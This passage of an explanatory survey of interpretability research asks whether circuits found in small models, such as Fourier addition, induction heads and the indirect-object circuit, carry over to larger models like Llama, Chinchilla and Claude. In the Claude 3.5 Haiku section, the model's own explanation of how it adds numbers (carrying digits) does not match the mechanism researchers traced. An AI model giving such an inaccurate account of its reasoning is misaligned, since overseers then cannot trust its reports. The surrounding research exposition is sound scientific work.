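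The heads' positions were much less consistent. In Pythia 14M, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, the scores showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers. Unlike the developmental results, the positional results also depended on how Trott defined the score.

Previous-token heads consistently appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher peaks in larger models than in smaller ones. Two models of different sizes also had more similar growth curves if both were relatively large.

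### What models this small can establish

Researchers can train the same small model nine times to see what changes, which is impractical at the frontier. Trott can therefore separate the effect of size from the effect of chance. The results show that one simple component develops on a predictable schedule when the data and general design stay the same, but its position can still vary. A claim that a component always sits in a certain layer therefore needs support from more than one training run.

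Trott measured where the heads attend but did not ablate them, so the experiment does not show that they do the same job in each model. The largest model tested has only about 29 times as many parameters as the smallest, while Llama 3.1 405B has about 1,000 times as many as the largest. The trend towards higher peaks cannot continue indefinitely, because the score has a maximum of 1. The tested models are also too weak to do many of the things that make frontier models a concern, so studying them cannot show how a model does those things.

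Trott agrees that the case is narrow and presents it as a minimum test, because findings that did not generalise between near-identical models would be unlikely to generalise in harder cases. Passing the test leaves wider generalisation possible but gives little evidence of how far it extends. Few developers release several seeds or many checkpoints, which Trott says makes the question harder to study but no less important.

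Trott points out that interpretability researchers have generally hoped for universal results, although they could aim only to describe individual models. Even if automated tools made it easy to find the circuits in each new model directly, Trott argues, researchers would still need a theory to make sense of so many separate descriptions. A company with good tools could still simply examine its own model, but university researchers who cannot inspect that model's internals would have to generalise from others.

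### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason to expect findings to transfer. It proposes that neural networks' internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become larger and more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data.

Researchers can compare two networks by giving both the same inputs and finding, for each input, the k other inputs with the most similar activations in each network. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the networks have in common. If the networks share seven of an input's ten neighbours, that input contributes 0.7 to the average.

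Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. They then gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, using 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched the vision models' nearest neighbours among the images. The highest score was only 0.16, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and the maximum is 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong alignment.

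They give three reasons for convergence. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from. A larger model is more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and they suggest this tendency grows with model size.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one caption. They consider models that learn which observations tend to occur close together. For observations a and b, the best representation f satisfies

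f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. Matching images and captions have the same probabilities, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same pattern of similarities. Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not strictly apply to them.

### Challenges to the hypothesis

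Part of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some similarity scores rise with the length of a model's activation vectors, even when the two sets of activations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they have more chances of a high score. To correct for both, the team shuffled the image–caption pairs many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

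After this correction, a common measure of overall similarity no longer rose steadily with model size. Its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that convergence extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they built the shortest network of links connecting all the inputs, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also increased with model size after the same correction. When they also required the lengths of the links to match closely, the score fell to about 5% of its previous value.

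Both teams used the original 1,024 pairs, which may be too few. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so two models can score well by sorting inputs into the same broad categories. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the pool to 15 million images and captions, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With a pool of one million, stronger language models no longer matched the vision model better. Recent language models also matched it less well than the original trend predicted from their scores on reasoning tests. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers disagree about convergence partly because they use different criteria for alignment.

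These challenges mostly concern comparisons of images with text. Comparisons between language models matter more for interpretability, and the evidence for them is stronger. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed far more similar in the larger pools, scoring 0.35 to 0.62. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared 24 open-weight language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In every pair of models, layers at the same relative depth tended to place the same inputs near each other, while layers at different depths within one model did not.

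This fits with Trott's finding that the position of previous-token heads varies, because Wolfram and Schein compared residual streams, which can be similar at a given depth even if one head acts a layer earlier or later. Their result is evidence for a shared general phenomenon but not for shared mechanisms, since two models can place the same inputs close together through different steps.

### Reasons to expect differences

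A small model has no mechanism to study for a task that only larger models can do. Chen and colleagues found a related limit when they ran the early layers of GPT-2 small, converted the activations with a map, and passed them to the later layers of GPT-2 medium. The combined model had a prediction error of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium. The larger model's later layers could not make up for what the smaller model had failed to represent. Similarly, the features of a sparse autoencoder converted from Gemma 2 2B to 9B can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions.

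A larger model may also differ from a small one because it has more components, and so more ways to produce the same output. If it spreads a task over many heads, or has more of the backup heads described earlier, disabling the counterpart of a small model's crucial head would change little. Huh and colleagues expect the preference for simple solutions to limit this variety, but that part of their argument is a hypothesis.

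Differences in architecture can rule out some kinds of correspondence. Mamba, for example, is a language model without attention heads, so it can perform the same function as an attention circuit but not with the same parts. Some large models, including DeepSeek-R1, send each token through only a few of the many MLP blocks in a layer. A circuit in such a model may depend on which blocks a token passes through, whereas in Pythia and GPT-2 every token passes through the same ones.

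Training also differs, because companies put their frontier models through extensive post-training, whereas the Pythia models only learned to predict text. How much this matters depends on the finding. Using a form of activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B, Du and colleagues found that the base and post-trained versions store facts in almost the same places, with correlations of at least 0.98 on every dataset. A result about stored facts is therefore more likely to hold after post-training than one about refusal, which a model learns mainly during post-training.

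## Arithmetic, from one-layer networks to a commercial model

Researchers have studied addition in single-layer networks, in open language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and in one company's commercial model, so the same task can be followed from small models to large ones. Every sum also has a known answer, which makes explanations easier to check than for most of what language models do.

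### Grokking and the Fourier algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 60 + 70 gives 17 instead of 130. The main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and roughly 230,000 parameters.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the team trained the network on 30% of them. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

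By examining the trained parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network finds its answers. It treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding, which gives each token its starting vector, supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
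3. For each possible answer c, the output step computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the results for several frequencies. The total is the logit of c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. When c is the correct answer, this happens at every frequency. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows what each contributes for 60 + 70, assuming all five have equal weight.

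| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, 25 would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, 17. With all five frequencies, the closest wrong answers are 1 and 33, which score about half as much as 17.

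Several kinds of evidence support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons mostly follow a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests the rest was noise.

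The team also used the algorithm to explain grokking. At each stage of training, they measured the network's performance with only the five frequencies and without them. The network first memorised the training answers, then gradually built the Fourier circuit between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its accuracy on new questions hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, removed the memorised answers. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training data there was no delay. The delay therefore comes more from the training setup than from arithmetic.

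The algorithm also appears outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same Fourier structure in a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another, and shows by intervention that the network's accuracy depends on this structure.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that are almost the same can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two networks they had trained to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention weights so that every position counted equally. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but only the standard one used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

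The Clock has to multiply values from a by values from b, which attention makes possible. The network with fixed attention averaged the two points instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and the midpoint between 8 and 10 in the direction of 9. Both pairs add up to 6 (18 wraps around to 6), and 3 and 9 are on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which MLP layers compute easily. The regions around the lines look like slices, so the team called this algorithm the Pizza.

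For one circle, the two algorithms give an answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock it is 0.87 for 2 and 4, but 0 for 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every possible answer gets the same score. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network was 32.8% accurate when the team kept only one circle and 91.4% accurate when they kept three.

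The extra factor also helps identify the algorithm. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. As attention strength increased, the learned algorithm switched quite abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock, and the switch came at a higher attention strength in wider networks.

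Many networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks placed numbers on circles at all, compared with between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. These percentages include networks with weakened attention, so they are not estimates for ordinary transformers, but the circular solution did become less common as soon as the networks had more than one layer.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different mechanisms depends on the level of description. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) look for a single abstract algorithm behind the various circuits. Even if one exists, a researcher who had studied only the Clock network would wrongly predict which sums are difficult for the Pizza network.

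### Three explanations of permutation networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them that meets certain conditions. Another is S5, the 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five objects, which are combined by doing one after the other. Three teams studied small networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine these permutations, and each team gave a different explanation of how the networks did it.

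In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a generalisation of the Fourier algorithm. In their account, the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method becomes the Clock. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the main network's logits. When the team removed the product for one family from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

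Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed, and the networks varied in which families of matrices they used and how many. They concluded that universality holds in a weak form, in which networks share a general algorithm but differ somewhat arbitrarily in the details. They found no support for a strong form, in which every network learns the same features and circuits.

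Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number. They argue that neurons instead detect cosets, which are sets of permutations with something in common, such as moving object 1 to position 5. In their account, one neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first permutation and one of the same five values from the second. The two values cancel if and only if the combined permutation moves object 1 to position 5, so the neuron rules out that placement when it is active. With 25 such tests, one for each pairing of five objects and five positions, the network can identify any of the 120 permutations.

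Stander and colleagues tested the coset account's predictions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two inputs should stop them from cancelling, and when the team did this, accuracy fell to 0%. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed both signs, as the account predicts. The neurons lose information because they output zero whenever their input is negative, so taking the absolute value instead should work better. Making that change reduced the loss further. The matrix account does not predict this last result, and much of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well.

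Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They wrote programs that take a network's parameters and a proposed explanation, and calculate an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should give a similar figure with less computation. For all 100 networks they trained, the coset explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy.

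Their explanation combines the earlier two. They found that the networks do use the matrices, but apply them to small sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. This gives each neuron both the matrix pattern that Chughtai and colleagues saw and the coset pattern that Stander and colleagues saw. With the new explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. They could not guarantee any accuracy for roughly half of the networks, and when they inspected those, they found that many did not match the explanation.

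An explanation can be correct and still get a guarantee of 0% if the program was too cautious in turning it into a proof. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method, and the results were qualitatively similar. Passing those tests was therefore only weak evidence that a network uses cosets. All three teams had advantages that nobody has with a large language model, including a tiny network, a task mathematicians fully understand, and the ability to check every possible input.

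### Numbers as a helix in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

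They found that all three models represent a number a approximately as a combination of nine quantities. One is a itself, which grows in a straight line. The other eight are the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and they call this larger combination a helix too. The periods suit decimal numbers, since period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones and period 10 tracks the last digit.

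If a model adds the angles, as in the Clock, 36 + 59 works like this:

- With period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5.
- With period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95.

All four circles return to the same place after 100, so only the straight-line part can tell 95 from 195.

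To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then copied in the activation for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34. Copying only the helix approximation of the activation raised it by 7.21. Copying a general-purpose summary of the same size, made from the nine directions in which the activations vary most, raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than that summary for multiplication, integer division and a simple equation, so the models probably use additional structure for those tasks.

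The paper then traces the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent a and b to the last token. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLP layers turn it into the answer. When only 1% of its neurons were active and the rest were fixed at their average values, GPT-J completed 80% of the prompts.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" identifies the helices for a and b that enter the MLP layers and the helix for a + b that comes out, but could not isolate how the layers turn one into the other. It suggests that the layers may use the trigonometric identities from the one-layer network. The evidence for the a + b helix was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The paper notes that models may learn other algorithms at other scales, and that a model such as Gemma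 2 9B, which receives each digit as a separate token, must need additional steps.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B add, subtract, multiply and divide. It used activation patching to find a circuit for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. The circuit consists of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers, and it reproduces 96% of the model's performance on problems the model gets right. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late MLP layer were enough for each operation.

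Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one active neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. Each raises the logit of 158 only slightly, but together they make it the most likely answer. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics", because no single neuron solves the problem and the order of the heuristics does not matter. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

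To check that the rules matter, the team disabled all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums where that rule applied, and by less on other sums. Disabling neurons for several rules that applied to the same sum did far more damage than disabling an equal number of important neurons whose rules did not apply, and this effect appeared in models of different sizes. The team reports similar results for the 70-billion-parameter model, which has about 300,000 times as many parameters as the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

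The heuristics developed differently from the grokking circuit. The team examined Pythia-6.9B's training checkpoints from step 23,000 onward. At that first checkpoint, the earliest at which the model was good at arithmetic, the same kind of rules already explained most of its performance. The neurons used by the finished model took on their roles gradually, and the team found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

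### Whether the two accounts conflict

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot fully explain their disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use no robust algorithm for arithmetic, and they regard Fourier features as one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock, but say it may be one of several methods working together.

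Much of the evidence is compatible, since Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how a model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to one position on the period-10 circle would seem to follow a rule for a particular last digit, and one that responds to part of the straight line would seem to follow a rule for a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the activity of GPT-J's important neurons rises and falls with the same periods as the helix.

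Researchers disagree about how the MLP layers produce the helix for a + b, a step that nobody has isolated. The layers may multiply sines and cosines as the identities require, which would give the model a general method, with errors caused by noise. Or they may build the helix from many separate rules, in which case the model only appears to rotate and could fail wherever the rules are weak. Nikankin and colleagues offer some evidence for separate rules. Llama 3 8B had plenty of matching rules for the sums it got wrong, but on average those rules contributed slightly less to the correct answer than the rules for sums it got right. However, noise in a rotation might produce a similar pattern.

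*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes how language models carry out arithmetic as a question that still lacks a unified answer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) extends the neuron-level approach to sums written as symbols, text and code. This matters because a rule that works for only one way of writing a sum would explain little of what larger models can do.

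### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's 2025 report *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model. Haiku was the company's small, fast model at the time, not its most capable one. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret, then traced which features contributed to the answer for a given prompt.

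For 36 + 59, they found two main paths that run in parallel. One path approximates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums of roughly 92. In the other, which handles the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that combination, which supports answers ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

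The lookup feature was also active outside written sums, when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The model has to add 36 to 1959, so a 6 and a 9 again give a final digit of 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. They found no sign of that method in the paths they had traced.

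Parts of the small-network account reappear in the commercial model. Its feature for answers that end in 5 repeats every ten numbers, so it carries the same information as the period-10 circle in GPT-J. The one-layer network also relied on repeating patterns, but their frequencies were unrelated to decimal digits because its inputs contained none. Both models combine several clues that are each ambiguous. The one-layer network could hardly separate 17 from 25 using frequency 14 alone, and the commercial model cannot separate 85 from 95 using only its last-digit path.

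The approximate path has no counterpart in the one-layer network. Numbers that wrap around have no overall size, so estimating the answer's size would not help. Anthropic's researchers also describe memorised combinations of digits, which are closer to the bag of heuristics than to the Clock. This description may partly result from their method, which breaks a computation into separate features and could represent a smooth rotation as a set of lookup entries. Outsiders cannot check this because the model is closed.

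The finding that models represent numbers periodically has transferred further than the Clock mechanism. All of these experiments required the model to give the answer as its next token. A model that first writes out its working, or uses a calculator, may depend much less on these circuits.

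## Attention circuits, from GPT-2 small to 70 billion parameters

Language models do much of their arithmetic in MLP layers, but tasks such as repeating a phrase or keeping track of names depend more on attention heads. Researchers worked out the best-known attention circuits in small models, then looked for the same or similar circuits in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

### Induction heads

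An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it works together with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains token A, then token B, and some time later A again:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends to the token just before it and adds a record to B's residual stream that this token was A.
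2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query that matches any position with such a record of A.
3. The key at B contains the record, so the induction head attends strongly to B.
4. The head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

The induction head depends on the record that the earlier head wrote, so the circuit requires at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues found it in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. The circuit works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so they test for it with a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise the logit of that following token.

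Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads do much more than copy, and that they account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to improve its predictions using material in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. In models of every size with more than one layer, this measure improved sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too.

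"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models. Its evidence was stronger for small models, where removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models with MLP layers, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the paper describes its case as circumstantial.

Later ablations show that models differ in how many heads they rely on, even for literal copying. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads cut a model's gain from repetition by between 3.6% and 63.7%. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, where other heads seem to have compensated. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that a handful of heads were necessary for this kind of copying in each of three models with about a billion active parameters. In two of them, removing other heads from the same layers did no harm.

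### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained a longer circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across more than 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference between the two logits averaged 3.56.

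To solve the task, a model can find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that roughly carry out this procedure.

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | At "went", records that the token before it was "John" |
| Induction | At the second "John", finds that record and signals that "John" is a repeat |
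| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends directly to the first and gives the same signal |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", reads the signal and turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | At "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | At "to", lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Takes over the copying if the ordinary name movers are disabled |

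The induction heads here attend to "went", the token that followed the first "John", but, unusually, the model does not then predict "went". Later heads use the induction heads' output mainly for the position of the first "John". When the team altered the position information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads, the logit difference dropped almost as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads. Substituting a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

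Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component that uses it, while path patching changes it only along chosen paths, such as the direct path to the logits. This separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no correct answer.

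The team found the name movers first. They then patched the routes from earlier heads into the name movers' queries, which revealed the S-inhibition heads, and repeated the process until they reached the heads that detect the repeated name. They also checked what the heads do. For example, when they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five most favoured tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

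With all other heads fixed at average values, the circuit produced a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. But when the team disabled all the name movers in the full model, the difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The team suggests this redundancy may come from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Because of the backups, they set a harder test, called completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. This held for heads chosen at random and for whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for the sets of heads that made the two results differ most, the gap reached up to 3.09, almost the size of the original logit difference. The model evidently had ways of doing the task,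 or interactions between heads, that they had not identified.

The explanation helped Wang and colleagues predict an error. If the model detects repeated names, mentioning Mary again should cause mistakes. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also did not explain the MLP layers, although the model failed when they disabled every MLP layer after the first.

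A brief look at GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large, again showed only a few heads directly affecting the answer. But some of them did not attend to either name, so the larger model seemed to be doing something more complicated.

### The circuit in larger Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed this circuit and three others through the training of the Pythia models. The other three are for choosing a pronoun that fits a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a war's end date with a year later than its start. They tested performance in models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but searched for circuits only up to 2.8 billion because of the compute required.

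Path patching every connection at every checkpoint would have been too slow, so they used gradients to estimate how much corrupting each connection would reduce the model's performance. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of that performance. For the indirect object algorithm, they used path patching to measure how much each step contributed.

In models of different sizes, the main types of attention head appeared at similar points in training. Induction heads usually formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do the task with much the same algorithm. In Trott's terms, the circuits matched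 more in function and timing than in position.

The algorithm was also similar across the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers and a related type of head, copy-suppression heads, accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer. However, Pythia 160M, unlike the larger models, did not use duplicate-token heads. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already appeared, helped the Pythia models by suppressing the repeated name, but in GPT-2 small they lowered the logit of the correct name.

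Larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit ranged from 0.6 for pronouns to 0.9 for dates. The larger circuits may not take up a larger share of the model, since Pythia 70M has 48 heads and Pythia 2.8B has 1,024. Components also changed less during training in the larger models.

These results are good evidence that a circuit found in a small Pythia model can guide work on a larger one. But all the models were trained on the same data, and Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do. They warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

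### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how a model picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, which smaller models in the same family could not do. They worked at Google DeepMind and had access to the internals of Chinchilla, the company's closed 70-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, Chinchilla chose the correct letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller version did slightly better, at 32%, when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it had some of the knowledge but could not connect an answer to its label.

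The team studied how Chinchilla finds the letter of the correct answer, not how it determines which answer is correct. They multiplied each component's output by the model's final matrix to calculate how much the component directly raised the correct letter's logit. Of the 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the team copied the outputs of these 45 components from one question into the model's run on another, the model recovered most of its accuracy on the first question.

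The researchers had thought the model might work somewhat like an induction circuit, by storing each letter with the text of its answer and copying it from there. Instead, the heads that produced the answer attended to the letters themselves. The main steps appear to be:

1. "Content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt.
2. "Correct letter" heads use this information to find the matching label.
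3. They copy that letter and raise its logit.

Other heads always favoured a particular letter or attended to all four about equally, so the model combined a general method with more specialised parts.

To understand how a correct letter head picks out the right label, Lieberum and colleagues compressed its queries and keys to three dimensions, which did not reduce performance on the normal questions. The keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The team guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "third item". If so, the compressed version should work equally well with other labels.

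The compressed version worked only partly with other labels. It recovered between a third and half of the loss when the labels were random letters such as O, E, B and P. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore use a mixture of list position and the identity of particular letters.

Researchers used standard methods to locate important components in a 70-billion-parameter model, but could not fully explain what those components represent. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not say why. They analysed mainly the final steps of the circuit and did not confirm every connection between the steps. They could not use a circuit from a smaller model as a guide, because the smaller models could not do the task.

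### Function vectors

Induction explains how a model can repeat a pattern, but people often use prompts to teach a new task, which is called few-shot learning. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model answers "late", although that word does not appear in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few heads carry a representation of the task, which researchers can extract as a single vector.

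They first average each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and insert one head's average output as the model runs. The head's score is

P(correct answer, with the head's average inserted) − P(correct answer, without it)

After averaging this score over many tasks, they select the highest-scoring heads. The function vector for a task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

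v_t = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₙ

In GPT-J they used 10 of the 448 heads, and in Llama 2 70B they used 100 of 5,120.

To test a vector, they add it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. It covers only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples.

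| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When a prompt asked GPT-J what a word usually means, adding the antonym vector raised the share of replies containing the word's antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%. Adding a vector in a late layer had much less effect, which suggests that the vector starts a procedure that later layers carry out. The vector identifies the task but does not show how the model finds the antonym.

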